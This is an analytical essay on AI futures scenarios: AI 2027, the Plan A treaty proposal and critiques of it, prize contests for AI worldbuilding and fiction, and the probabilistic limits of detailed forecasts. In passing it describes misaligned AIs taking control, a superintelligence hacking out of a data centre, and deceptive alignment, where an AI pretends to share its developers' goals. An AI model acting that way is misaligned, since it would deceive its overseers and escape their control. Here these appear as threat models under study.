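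Retraining is one example of a policy that can be tested this way. Its supporters reason that earlier waves of automation created new kinds of work. Someone testing the policy asks them to describe what happens after AI has automated all knowledge work. They might answer that displaced workers would move into manual jobs, or into jobs where customers want a human. The tester then asks whether there are enough of those jobs, and how long it will be before automated researchers solve robotics and machines take the manual jobs too. The AI Futures Project concludes that retraining is a bad proposal, because AGI can also do the jobs people would retrain for.

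That is true in the future they have in mind, but the same policy works in Augmented Growth. The team accept that someone can reject their scenario as implausible, and they count the resulting argument about which future is likelier as one of the benefits. They also accept that a modest policy needn't solve everything, but its supporters should then find a story in which it makes a difference and ask how much they had to change the likeliest future to get there.

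Another example adds to AI 2027 a law that makes AI companies liable for harm. In the scenario, OpenBrain is using an AI it may not control to speed up research fiftyfold, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The law might have prevented some risky product launches earlier, but it does not affect whether OpenBrain switches the AI off.

The team's best example is a mistake they made while planning a new scenario. They wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had built a superhuman coder, then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking compliance, much of which did not exist. So they added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story. They say this also changed which policies they consider urgent now. The team noticed the gap only when they had to put two events in order, though a good policy analyst might have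 spotted it without writing any fiction.

Passing such a test proves little. The team compare it to requiring a blueprint from a construction firm, which helps weed out bad bids but doesn't make a bid good. They also warn that a writer may become more confident after filling in the details while remaining confused about the parts she skipped. The biggest risk, they say, is fixating on one future that may not be very likely. One reader of the post objected to the question about equilibrium, arguing that political leaders often act out of pride or on a whim, so a story in which everyone follows their interests may be less realistic than one in which they don't.

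### AI 2040: Plan A

The team's planned scenario became *AI 2040: Plan A*, the largest application of scenario scrutiny so far. Larsen, Dean, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote it with Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt.

The AI Futures Project bases its plan on several assumptions. AI companies will probably build smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years. The leading company will have only a small lead and won't slow down alone. If the race continues, humans will lose control of their AIs, and even if the AIs are obedient, a handful of people will command the only superintelligences. Someone who rejects the first assumption has little reason to want the plan, and someone who expects the leading company to have a two-year lead might prefer a simpler plan.

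In the story, the two governments make a deal in 2029, a year before AI would otherwise have taken over AI research. Its main parts are:

- **Transparency.** Companies publish their research, including nearly all their training code, though not the finished models.
- **Verification.** Monitoring equipment on data centre networks lets each side check what the other is training.
- **Limits on research.** Regulators ban the most dangerous directions and restrict the discovery of better training methods, since nobody can undiscover a method.
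- **A controlled climb.** Companies keep improving AI until it is about as capable as people can safely control, and then pause.
- **Deterrence.** The powers enter what the authors call "mutually assured compute destruction", by analogy with nuclear weapons.

Because research is public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. They spend the 2030s working on alignment, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

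The authors recommend only that the plan be adopted, and they offer the effects that follow as predictions. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes only good choices while everyone else behaves naturally, which includes trying to thwart America. In the British scenarios, by contrast, the government reading them does nothing new. Both groups avoid predicting what their own readers will do, which is sensible if the aim is to advise them.

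### Objections to Plan A

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks the exercise fails here because a stress test can't simply assume the political transformation that the plan depends on. He notes that the individual authors give Plan A only a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and that they estimate a roughly 48% chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Timewell (2026), in a company column, reports that they give a 25% to 50% chance to Plan D, their name for a continued race. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* likened the politics to a fairy tale. Kokotajlo told Semafor that he was aiming for careful analysis rather than persuasion, and that he hoped savvier people would write something more compelling.

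Friedman is right that the story can't show the deal is achievable, but it can help show whether the deal would be worth having, which a president would want to know before committing political capital to it. The authors tell other people to check that every actor follows its incentives, yet they exempt the US government. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post described one incentive they had neglected. If voters come to fear AI companies, the simplest promise a candidate can make is to take the companies over, and a government that believes superintelligence is coming may not want to leave it in private hands anyway.

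The most detailed exchange was with Séb Krier, who works at an AI company and used to work for the UK government. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes his criticisms at length and answers them one at a time. Krier called the plan's account of China naive because it amounts to saying that China will agree since the plan solves everyone's problems. The authors reply that China's present position is terrible, and that its leaders will recognise this as AI improves and America stays ahead. That gives China a reason to negotiate, but it is less clear why America would give up an increasingly valuable lead, except that in the story it has become frightened of losing control.

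Krier also fears the state more than the companies. Monitoring equipment and the power to shut down computing would be useful to a repressive government, and he argues that the plan's safeguards would catch countries cheating on the deal but would not stop a government abusing it. The authors answer that an American president can already commandeer companies under emergency law or block their products with export controls, and that publishing the research lets outsiders see what only the government can see now. One commenter pointed out that a president who uses those powers today loses a lot of political support and may be defeated in court. A treaty that makes the powers routine would make them politically easier to use. The authors concede that their plan has a real disadvantage if government involvement in AI is predictably bad.

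The economics attracted the harshest criticism. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, argues that the economic case is weak even for readers who accept the technological one. Adapting a legal maxim about lying witnesses, he argues that readers can reasonably treat a whole scenario as absurd if one of its key premises plainly is. In a footnote to the scenario, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, even with strict limits on AI and robots in force. That is an average of roughly 70% a year, compared with about 3% in recent decades.

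Krier thinks the authors move too quickly from AI that can perform a task to robots that are reliable, legal to deploy and built into working organisations, and from there to factories that reproduce themselves. He doesn't expect growth to reach 50% in 2032, or permit fees to pay for an income of $1 million a year for every American in 2035. The authors reply that they have explained their reasoning at length and that he doesn't engage with it. They suspect he doubts that AI will ever be capable enough to automate the whole supply chain. One commenter disputes this, arguing that people can believe in superintelligence without expecting it to transform the economy extremely fast.

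Pethokoukis's maxim is too strong for a plan whose parts can be judged separately. The promise that everyone will be rich depends on growth of 70% a year, and so may some of the public support that a ten-year agreement would need. Readers who share his doubts have reason to discount those parts heavily, but they can still consider the rest, such as publishing AI research or developing verification technology, because the case for these does not depend on such growth.

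Krier's complaint about the format applies to every scenario in this section. He says it isn't hard to design a story that favours a particular outcome, and that detail creates a false sense of coherence. The authors say their experience was the reverse, because ideas they liked kept turning out to be inconsistent with other parts of the plan. Both can be true, because consistency rules out many stories but still leaves the authors plenty to choose from. They largely agree with him on another point, as they wish they had separated description from recommendation more clearly, and they regard mixing the two as an inherent difficulty of the format.

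Larsen (2026) defends *Plan A* by saying that nobody has publicly worked through a rival proposal in nearly as much depth, and asks for competing scenarios. Until some exist, critics are comparing a plan with known faults to plans that nobody has checked for them.

### Covering more futures or making a checkable claim

An official with five scenarios is less likely to be unprepared for what happens than one who has read only AI 2027. If that one forecast is wrong about the speed of takeoff, the second official may have designed her whole policy for conditions that never occur. This is a strong reason to plan with a set of scenarios, and the AI Futures Project partly accepts it. The team say that policies should also work in many other plausible worlds, and they want to write more scenarios themselves.

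The drawback of a set is that it is very hard to prove wrong. CFG and the Government Office for Science both declined to say how likely their scenarios are, and the office adds that the real future will include elements of each. With five contrasting stories, nearly any event will resemble something in one of them. Kokotajlo and colleagues named a year and gave numbers, so readers can find out where they went wrong and decide how much to trust them next time.

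A set of scenarios can still fail by leaving something out, and its writers could make such omissions easier to detect. In 2030 someone could score the real world on the office's six uncertainties and check whether the result is close to any of the five scenarios. If AI outperforms human experts by then but few organisations use it, officials who relied on the 2026 set will have tested their policies against the wrong combinations.

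Attaching rough probabilities would help more. The office is right that calculating probabilities can't resolve deep uncertainty, and false precision could mislead its readers, but the official with the retraining scheme still has to set a budget. A large scheme makes sense if Augmented Growth is likely and very little sense if Take-Off is, so any budget she chooses will rest on an unwritten guess about the odds.

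## What scenario and worldbuilding contests have produced

Larsen and his co-authors have asked for scenarios that compete with *Plan A*. One way to get them is to offer prizes, as several organisations have done since 2022 for depictions of a future with advanced AI. In most of these contests, the organisers decided in advance whether that future would be good.

### A good 2045, by assumption

Early in 2022, a non-profit organisation best known for warning about catastrophic risks asked the public to imagine that advanced AI had gone well. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, the organisers invited individuals and teams to try worldbuilding, which means designing a coherent fictional world. Unlike Kokotajlo, worldbuilders usually start from the end state, and here the organisers had already settled much of it:

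- The year is 2045, and AGI has existed for at least five years.
- Technology is developing quickly, and AI is changing one sector after another.
- The United States, the European Union and China have kept an uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are catching up fast.
- There have been no major wars or other global disasters.
- The world is not a dystopia, and its prospects are good.

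A world had to be plausible, aspirational and consistent with these premises, but it did not have to be probable, because the organisers told entrants that worldbuilding is not prediction.

A full entry took a lot of work. Each team wrote a timeline from 2022 to 2045 with at least two events and one statistic for every year, which meant almost fifty events. Gaps counted against a team, and a timeline covering fewer than ten years meant disqualification. The team also wrote two short stories, totalling up to 2,000 words, that each followed one person through a day in 2045. It then answered 14 questions in up to 3,750 words and made an original piece of art, music or video.

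The questions were hard to answer vaguely. Entrants had to explain how AGI had stayed under control, whether one AI system was far more powerful than the rest, and how the world had avoided an arms race. They also had to give the life expectancy of the richest 1% and the poorest 20%, and name the human rights that Americans enjoyed less fully than in 2022. An entrant who wrote that AI had made everyone rich also had to say how much inequality had changed, and why.

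Readers of the launch post objected mainly to the premises. One expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, and so thought no plausible story could follow the rules. Someone who had helped to set the rules replied that the aim was a scenario that was interesting but not too interesting, and that takeoff might be slow. At the time, forecasters on Metaculus gave about a 20% chance that takeoff would last more than five years. On that estimate, the premise was unlikely even without the organisers' additional requirement of lasting peace.

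Another commenter's objection applies to any hopeful scenario. Whether the future goes well depends partly on things nobody can choose, such as the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. A writer who has to reach a good ending will be tempted to set all of these to "easy mode". The commenter compared this to asking people in January 2020 for optimistic stories about COVID. They would have imagined a less infectious and less deadly virus, with better masks and vaccines. A government planning from those stories might have chosen lockdowns too weak to control the real virus but strict enough to damage the economy.

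The commenter advised the organisers to have entrants first depict a realistic situation and then the actions that would improve it, however difficult. This is a good rule for anyone writing a prescriptive scenario. The organisers added a note saying they had chosen the premises to focus entrants on how the world might avoid wars and catastrophes as AGI arrives. Whether the premises did this depended on how harshly the judges treated explanations that relied on luck.

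According to the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, 144 teams entered, made up of 352 people from 44 countries, and 20 became finalists. The institute advertised $100,000 in prizes at the launch and later described the total as "up to $100,000", but the prizes it listed add up to only $60,000: one of $20,000, two of $10,000, five of $2,000 and ten of $1,000. Up to five discretionary prizes of up to $2,000 each could raise this to $70,000. The institute does not explain the other $30,000 in either place, so $60,000 to $70,000 is the safer figure for the total prize money.

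### How two finalists made AI safe

In *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, Wagner recommends his favourites among the 20 finalists, including his own entry, World-88. In that world, AI is safe because governments become competent first. They adopt prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts, and liquid democracy, in which voters can hand their vote to someone they trust. Other countries copy the reforms to grow as fast as their rivals, and each reform makes the next one easier to pass. The improved governments then recognise the danger of misaligned AI and agree on a plan for developing superintelligence safely.

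This is a causal story, so a reader can see where it might fail. The rules require AGI to exist by 2040, which leaves the reforms at most 18 years to spread. They will spread only if they raise growth enough for rival governments to notice. The last step is much less detailed. Wagner's summary covers who would make the plan for safe superintelligence but not what would be in it, even though the plan has to solve the alignment problem. He later acknowledged in the comments on the Future of Life Institute's launch post that he was, in some ways, playing on easy mode.

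In World-429, people instead keep AGI away from practical affairs while narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, transforms everything. Most of them neither know nor care about the difference between the two. This satisfies the premise, because AGI can exist for years in a world that a reader still recognises. But the scenario needs a reason why nobody uses the AGI, when a company or government that did might gain a large advantage over its competitors. Wagner admires the entry for its pessimism about human motives and leading institutions, but that pessimism makes it harder to explain who enforces the restraint.

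In both worlds, social arrangements make AI safe, and neither summary describes a technical method. This focus may be sensible for writers who are not AI researchers, and the institute had asked several questions about institutions. A policymaker could therefore learn more from these entries about decision-making than about how to control an AI.

The other finalists varied widely. In one world, humanity builds hive minds in orbit around the sun. A Kenyan team replaced today's countries with digital nations, and another entry, partly drawn as a comic, had government by lottery and AI that lets people talk to animals. A joint team from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and another Cambridge research centre won a second prize, according to CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). Their world, Core Central, eventually moves beyond nation states.

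The Future of Life Institute made a podcast series about the winning worlds from its 2022 contest, in which it told listeners not to take the ideas as its endorsements. It had also hoped that entries would inspire its policy work, as a 2019 worldbuilding event had done. It is unclear whether the 2022 contest led to any particular policy.

### A contest about the danger

Two years later, the Future of Life Institute held another contest, *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024), with the opposite premise. Entrants had to explain to an audience of their choice, in any medium, what superintelligence is and how it might threaten humanity. The organisers wrote in the brief that if AI agents become more capable than people in every way, humanity should expect to lose control by default. They also listed some arguments against this view for entrants with sceptical audiences, but someone who thought superintelligence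 would be safe had no obvious way to win.

Nine judges scored the entries on three criteria. The most important was how effectively a work conveyed the risks. The others were scientific accuracy and plausibility, and whether the work could reach many people in many settings. The organisers explained that an unrealistic portrayal would probably fail to make an audience take the issue seriously, so accuracy mattered at least partly as a means of persuasion. That is a weaker requirement than the one Kokotajlo set himself.

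The Future of Life Institute (2024) announced five prizes of $10,000 each and received more than 180 entries between May and August 2024. The organisers liked one film so much that they added a $20,000 grand prize, bringing the total to $70,000 for six winners. Seven honourable mentions received no money.

The film, *Writing Doom* by Suzy Shepherd, is set in the writers' room of a television series, where the team has to make a superintelligence the villain of the next season. A newcomer with a background in machine learning helps them work out how and why it would become dangerous. Their discussion resembles a scenario workshop, in which people propose a plot and argue over whether it makes sense. The judges praised the film's script, range of viewpoints and accessibility, none of which depended on its events happening by a particular year.

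The other winners included six magazine covers from the future, each with a list of sources, and *ZARA MARS*, a graphic novel in which a spaceship captain discusses superintelligence with her ship's AI in 2052. One judge thought the novel's predictions were relatively accurate and said some sensationalism was to be expected in a comic. In *The Great Plan*, a president announces a wonderful plan, and nobody is allowed to ask what the new data centres are for. These works suit the purpose the Future of Life Institute gave in *Illustrating Superintelligence* (2024), which was to educate the public about serious risks.

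Many of the judges' criticisms concerned length and polish. One judge found a film of over 34 minutes too long and lowered its accessibility score. But one criticism concerned whether *Ctrl+Cmd*, a video game in which the player runs an AI company, models the world correctly. Justin Liang, a judge who works in compliance at Google, couldn't follow why nearly every technological advance in the game seemed to reduce the benefit to humanity. The game still earned an honourable mention.

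The contest probably led to some new work. The maker of one winning video, an interview with Yoshua Bengio, said Bengio would likely not have taken part without the contest. Entrants also had to submit unpublished material, though one honourable mention was partly finished before the contest began.

### The $2,500 offer for a rival to AI 2027

Kokotajlo's team, the AI Futures Project, asked for work much closer to its own, offering $2,500 to anyone who wrote a high-quality alternative scenario, whether more hopeful or less. The same programme offered $100 for finding an error and at least $250 for changing the team's mind on a forecast important enough to have substantially altered the story.

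Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that about 15 people submitted scenarios and that most of the entries were of very low quality. He looked mainly for plausibility, but he also wanted scenarios to be coherent, easy to read and comprehensive. Some entrants had skipped large parts of the timeline or left important questions unanswered.

Kokotajlo gave two examples of implausible entries. In one, life continued normally until a superintelligence suddenly hacked its way out of a data centre and took over. In another, the Pope gave a speech and the world moved harmoniously to global governance. He said that either could happen, but that he would take off some points. His judgements are reasonable but subjective, and a strict outsider might take off points for the slowdown ending of AI 2027, in which the researchers' new alignment methods happen to work.

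The team named three earlier scenarios that would have met their standard: *AI and Leviathan*, *A History of The Future* and *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*. Kokotajlo particularly praised *A History of The Future*, by Rudolf Laine, for qualities that entrants could have used as criteria for their own scenarios: it starts from the present, goes period by period, and covers what the AIs can do and why, the political consequences, ordinary people's lives and alignment.

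Kokotajlo also wanted entries from optimists, especially those who work at AI companies, with at least a tenth of the detail of AI 2027. He complained that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had published a dated account of the next few years that said little about how to make AI safe or who would control it. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's head Dario Amodei, had no dates and assumed that alignment would succeed. Neither piece was a contest entry, but Kokotajlo's complaints show that he thought a comprehensive scenario, even a hopeful one, had to explain how AI would be made safe.

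Yitzi did use AI 2027 as the starting point for a different story, though it is not clear that he entered it for the prize. In *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, a stock market crash, conflict over Taiwan and public protest slow the growth of computing power and delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that this could happen, but that each shock was too unlikely for a best-guess story, the same problem that Lifland had described. Yitzi improved on AI 2027 by including shocks, but he included more than anyone should expect. If each has a 30% chance, as Kokotajlo and colleagues supposed, and the shocks are independent, the chance of all three is below 3%.

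It isn't clear that anyone has won the $2,500. The team announced two confirmed bets but no scenario prize in the roundup of reactions that included this reply, published a few weeks after AI 2027. None of the posts the AI Futures Project (2025) published during the rest of that year announces a winner in its title, and Kokotajlo didn't mention one when he described the entries. The team may have paid someone privately, but there seems to be no public winner for other writers to learn from.

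### Fables, courses and a plan for a competition

Contests with shorter and looser tasks have attracted more entries for less prize money. *Announcing the AI Fables Writing Contest!* asked for stories of under 6,000 words that would help people understand the issues. It offered three prizes, of $1,500, $1,000 and $500, and the chance of a place at a writing retreat. The contest received between 33 and 40 stories, depending on how one counts them. Richard Ngo won with *The King and the Golem*, a story about whether anyone can ever justify trusting a person or a tool.

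Existential Hope is a programme of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes beneficial technology. Before submitting a world to Existential Hope's $10,000 AI Futures Challenge 2026, entrants had to take its free 90-minute online *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course*, whose assignments guided them through building that world. The organisers promised $5,000 for the best world overall and $1,000 each for the best visuals, transformative technology, transformed sector and institution, and for the most inspiring vision. They looked for worlds that were imaginative, coherent, hopeful, and ambitious in ways that readers could trace back to the present. Entries closed on 30 June 2026, and the organisers planned to name the winners in mid-July.

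The Foresight Institute's *Worldbuilding for a Hopeful AI Future* says that the institute created the course with the Future of Life Institute. A course lets people enter who wouldn't otherwise know where to begin. It may also make their worlds more alike, since they all learn the same method from the same teachers. The winner of an earlier challenge was Cities of Orare, which the Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Worldbuilding* describes as a future built around AI-powered prediction markets. World-88 also relied on prediction markets. This overlap probably reflects the idea's popularity among people who think about AI risk more than any special likelihood that such markets will govern the world.

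The Center for AI Safety's *Express interest for our upcoming fiction competition* invited writers to register their interest in a contest about plausible near-term futures. The centre, a research and advocacy organisation, was considering up to $25,000 in prizes and publication on its platform AI Frontiers. There is no sign that the competition has opened.

Another contest, Keep The Future Human, asked for digital media exploring the key messages of an essay of the same name by Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute. Graphic Competitions' *Keep The Future Human Creative Contest* lists more than $100,000 in prizes. Because entrants were illustrating an argument that someone else had already made, the contest was a good way to commission advocacy but was unlikely to produce unfamiliar scenarios.

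### Contests still open in October 2026

The largest new prize is for writing about a future without superintelligence. In GPU World's contest, *What if the world had one GPU per person?*, the organisers ask writers to suppose that frontier AI stopped improving on 1 September 2026 but kept getting cheaper, and that by 2040 everyone has constant access to an AI about as good as the best of 2026. The prizes total $100,000, with $40,000 for first place. Entries can be fiction or nonfiction, must be 1,000 to 5,000 words long, and are due by 31 October. The novelist Neal Stephenson, the writer Gwern Branwen and the investor Matt Huang will read the ten entries that pass a first screening. The organisers expect to announce the winners in December.

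This premise is useful even if it is unlikely. The British government's 2026 set has no scenario in which progress stops this year, so an official who wants to separate the effects of wider access from those of better AI might learn something from these entries. GPU World allows language models but discourages their use, on the grounds that they make writing less original and that the flaws become obvious when judges read many such entries together.

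Three other prizes show how broad this kind of contest has become:

- Existential Hope will pay $10,000 for the best short, shareable piece about a realistic and hopeful future. The deadline is 1 November 2026, and one criterion is "meme potential".
- The Protopian Prize's *The Fiction Contest* is for stories about gradual, achievable improvement, with separate awards for public AI and democratic futures.
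- Cambridge Digital Minds' *Inter-AI Morality Prize* is for research on how AI systems treat one another. Its organisers accept predictions and scenarios alongside experiments and proposed rules, with a first prize of $20,000 and a deadline of 1 May 2027.

### What happens when the prize is for arguments

Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, ran the AI Worldviews Contest in 2023 to find out whether its views on AI were wrong. It offered six essay prizes worth $225,000 in total. It also published the ranges of its judges' probability estimates, which were about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043 and about 5% to 50% for an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070.

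Schukraft (2023) reported 135 submissions in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Open Philanthropy had offered the prizes to attract disagreement, and judging by their titles, most of the six winning essays argued that AGI is further away, or less dangerous, than many people in the field believe. One of the two first prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets are not pricing in transformative AI within 30 years. A second prize went to an essay arguing that deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals, has a less than 1% chance of arising by default.

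An essayist can defend one claim in depth without describing the rest of the future. A reader who disputes the essay about markets knows which evidence to look at, while a reader who disputes World-88 first has to work out which of its many events matter. But the essayist never has to check whether the claim fits with everything else that would be happening at the time, and scenario writers value that check. Schukraft warned readers not to treat the prizes as endorsements. The judges sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected, and he could easily imagine another panel reasonably choosing different winners.

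### How the rules shape the entries

| Contest | Task | What the organisers wanted | Prize money | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldbuilding, 2022 | Timeline, stories, answers and artwork for a good 2045 | Plausible, aspirational, consistent | $60,000–70,000 listed | 144 |
| AI Worldviews, 2023 | Argued essay | New considerations about timelines or risk | $225,000 | 135 |
| AI Fables | Story under 6,000 words | Better understanding of AI issues | $3,000 | 33–40 |
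| Superintelligence Imagined, 2024 | Work in any medium about the threat | Effective, accurate, accessible | $70,000 | Over 180 |
| AI 2027 alternatives, 2025 | Dated scenario | Plausible, coherent, readable, comprehensive | $2,500 each | About 15 |
| AI Futures Challenge, 2026 | Hopeful world, after a course | Imaginative, grounded, coherent, hopeful | $10,000 | Not known |

A contest's premise has the most obvious effect on its entries. The Future of Life Institute received 144 worlds in which AGI had gone well for one contest, and more than 180 works about how superintelligence might go badly for a later one. The difference came from the premises and had nothing to do with public opinion, so someone who read only the 2022 winners, or only the 2024 winners, would get a badly skewed idea of what people expect.

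The size of a prize matters less than how much work an entry takes. The AI Fables prizes totalled $3,000, about the same as the $2,500 prize for a single alternative to AI 2027, and attracted at least twice as many entries. A capable writer can finish a fable in a few days, whereas Kokotajlo spent about a month on his 2021 scenario. A researcher at an AI company is unlikely to give up a month for a chance at $2,500, so Kokotajlo's prize was probably least able to attract the people he most wanted to hear from. A larger prize might help, and so might paying for a promising outline before the author writes the rest.

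Entry requirements also select for things the organisers may not care about. Some readers of the 2022 launch post were confident writers who had no idea how to make the compulsory artwork. One planned to keep trying prompts in an image generator until it produced something decent. The requirement favoured teams that included an artist, which helped the institute find creative people but did not make the worlds more plausible.

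Winning one of these contests is not evidence that a scenario is likely, because none of them was designed to find the most probable future. The judges of the 2022 contest considered only worlds that met a set of demanding premises, and then preferred the more hopeful ones. Even if they had picked the most likely world the rules allowed, its overall probability would be its probability given the premises multiplied by the probability of the premises. A scenario can also be plausible and still very unlikely. All 20 finalists were presumably plausible, but at most one of those detailed worlds can come true, so their average probability is at most 5% and almost certainly far lower.

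Kokotajlo's contest came closest to rewarding probability, since plausibility was his main criterion, but a prize would have shown only that his team found a story convincing. In the bets the team offered in the same programme, events decide who gets paid. Diego Basch, for example, has bet $100 that AI will not reach the team's superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. A contest could also let events decide part of the prize, by holding back half of the money for whichever scenario proves most accurate after two years.

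Someone could try a version of that now with the 2022 worlds. If the 20 finalists filled in every year as instructed, their timelines contain at least 120 events and 60 statistics for 2023 to 2025. A low score would show how far worlds meant to be plausible had diverged from the real one within three years. It wouldn't show that the teams are bad forecasters, because they were free to choose unlikely events and statistics.

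## What a detailed story can and cannot say about probability

Any one worldbuilding entry is very unlikely to come true, mainly because it is so detailed, and a careful forecast has the same problem. In her jasmi.news interview, Sun told Kokotajlo that each step of AI 2027 may sound reasonable, but multiplying their probabilities together soon gives a very small number. The format might therefore create an illusion of certainty. Kokotajlo agreed that the chance of that exact scenario is "extremely small" and said that every added claim reduces it further, but he thinks people can still learn from such a story.

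### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each is 80% likely given that all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 11%. Each step will seem likely when the reader reaches it, but the whole story probably won't happen. With twenty such steps, the chance is about 1%. Two events can't be more likely together than either is alone, so adding a detail never makes a story more probable, although people in experiments often think it does.

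The result is also very sensitive to the estimate for each step. At 95% per step, the ten-step story has a 60% chance. Few people can tell an 80% event from a 95% one years in advance.

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Gary Marcus applied this reasoning to AI 2027's darker ending. He supposed that it needs eight conditions, gave each a 5% chance and, for simplicity, treated them as independent. That makes the ending's probability about 4 in 100 billion. But the conditions are surely related, since the next advance is more likely once AI has automated coding. If the first condition has a 5% chance and each of the other seven has a 60% chance once the earlier ones have come true, the probability is about 1 in 700. That is still small, but it is about 36 million times higher, and a government would treat such a chance of catastrophe very differently.

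The article *Multiple stage fallacy* gives an example of this mistake. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and so about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%. Someone estimating a late stage has to imagine that the candidate has already won the early ones, and it is hard to revise one's expectations enough in response to wins that haven't happened. Trump also won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention, so he didn't need to pass the sixth stage.

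Multiplying the probabilities is correct when every stage is necessary and each probability takes the earlier stages into account. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in the article, therefore goes too far when he advises people never to reason this way. One famous upset is also not enough evidence that the method usually fails. The ten-step story above already uses conditional probabilities, so its 11% is still valid. A better objection is that the story may be only one of many ways to reach the same outcome.

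### Many paths to one outcome

The following invented tree is for estimating how likely it is that AI will be doing most AI research by 2035, and it branches on three questions. The chance of a chip shortage is 40%. Strict regulation has a 40% chance without a shortage and a 50% chance with one. Researchers have a 50% chance of finding a much better training method, whatever happens with chips and regulation.

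| Chip shortage | Strict regulation | Better method | Chance of this path | AI does most AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 18% | From 2028 |
| No | No | No | 18% | From 2030 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 12% | From 2030 |
| No | Yes | No | 12% | From 2033 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 10% | From 2031 |
| Yes | No | No | 10% | Not by 2035 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 10% | From 2034 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 10% | Not by 2035 |

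No path has more than an 18% chance, so a scenario that followed any one of them would probably be wrong. But six of the eight end with AI doing most of the research, and together they have an 80% chance. A reader who thinks a chip shortage is 90% likely can keep the other numbers and get 55% for that outcome instead. Someone who had read only a story based on the first row couldn't work out either figure, because the story wouldn't cover the other seven paths.

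Climate researchers had a similar argument about emissions scenarios, whose developers declined to say how likely each one was. *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values* (2013), a workshop background note from the Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making, observes that the developers never gave the one strictly correct reason, which is that each scenario was a single line through a continuous space of possible futures and so had a probability of zero. A region around that line can have a probability above zero. Likewise, the chance that OpenBrain would run exactly 200,000 copies of an AI is close to zero, but someone could sensibly estimate the chance that the number would be between 100,000 and 400,000.

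Lifland told Filan that the AI 2027 team tried to choose the most likely answer to the broad questions, such as whether the AIs would be misaligned and how far the government would get involved. They then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely, such as the bioweapon. The team think that once misaligned AIs are running everything, humans would lose by some route or other. If they are right, removing the bioweapon from the story hardly changes the risk. But this argument only covers the end of the story, and a reader can still doubt that the AIs would be misaligned or that people would give them so much control.

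The most likely answer can also depend on how finely a writer divides the possibilities. If an AI has a 30% chance of having the goals its developers intended and a 7% chance of having each of ten different bad goals, the intended goals are the most likely single possibility, but the AI has a 70% chance of being misaligned. A writer who picks the most likely item from the detailed list would give the AI the intended goals, but would make it misaligned if they first decided whether it was aligned.

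### When a wrong date matters

A scenario can also be useful as a conditional claim about what would follow if AI took over AI research, regardless of when. In the invented tree, this happens in 2028 on one path and 2034 on another. A writer who chose the wrong year might still be right that the company would struggle to check research it no longer understood.

This only works for consequences that depend on the event and not on its date. In AI 2027, a Chinese rival is a few months behind when the committee votes on whether to slow down. If the vote came five years later, the gap might be two years, and a pause would be much less likely to let the rival catch up. The committee would probably have different members too.

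In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the scenario has the leading AI rapidly gain godlike economic and destructive powers while everyone else's economic and defensive capabilities stay roughly where they were. He leaves the date aside but says that his arguments become more compelling the longer AI takes to arrive. This makes sense, because extra years would give everyone else time to prepare. Kokotajlo apparently agrees that the date matters. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recalls in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* that Kokotajlo was much less pessimistic about superintelligence arriving after 2030 than before it.

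Some early errors do more than delay the story. Marcus writes in one place that a late milestone would push back everything after it, and in another that the whole scenario fails if any step doesn't happen. A delay leaves the conditional claim intact, but a missing step can destroy it if later events depend on that step. For example, AI 2027 assumes that AI systems superb at coding will soon become superb at choosing experiments. If they never do, research on AI methods might stay at roughly four times its unaided speed, and the story would no longer have a reason for superintelligence to arrive within the year. It would matter less if the theft of an AI model never took place, provided that China could keep up some other way.

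*Plan A* explicitly assumes a wise America, which Scott Alexander describes on Astral Codex Ten as wise "by narrative fiat". Readers who think a wise America very unlikely may still want to know whether China would accept its offer, especially if they work for the American president.

### The most likely year and the middle year

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 17% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the remaining 46% covering later years and the possibility that it never arrives. Her mode is 2027, the year with the highest probability. Her median is 2029, because her cumulative probability is 25% by the end of 2027, 42% by the end of 2028 and 54% by the end of 2029. She can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while believing there is a 75% chance that AGI will arrive later or never.

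The median of this kind of forecast is usually later than the mode. Harms explains that a war or a tough new law can delay AI far more than good luck can speed it up. Writing a scenario one step at a time can make its timeline even shorter compared with the median. Imagine three steps towards AGI, each with a 60% chance of taking six months and a 40% chance of taking two years. A writer who picks the likelier duration every time will produce a story that lasts 18 months. There is only a 22% chance that all three steps go that quickly, and the median total is three years.

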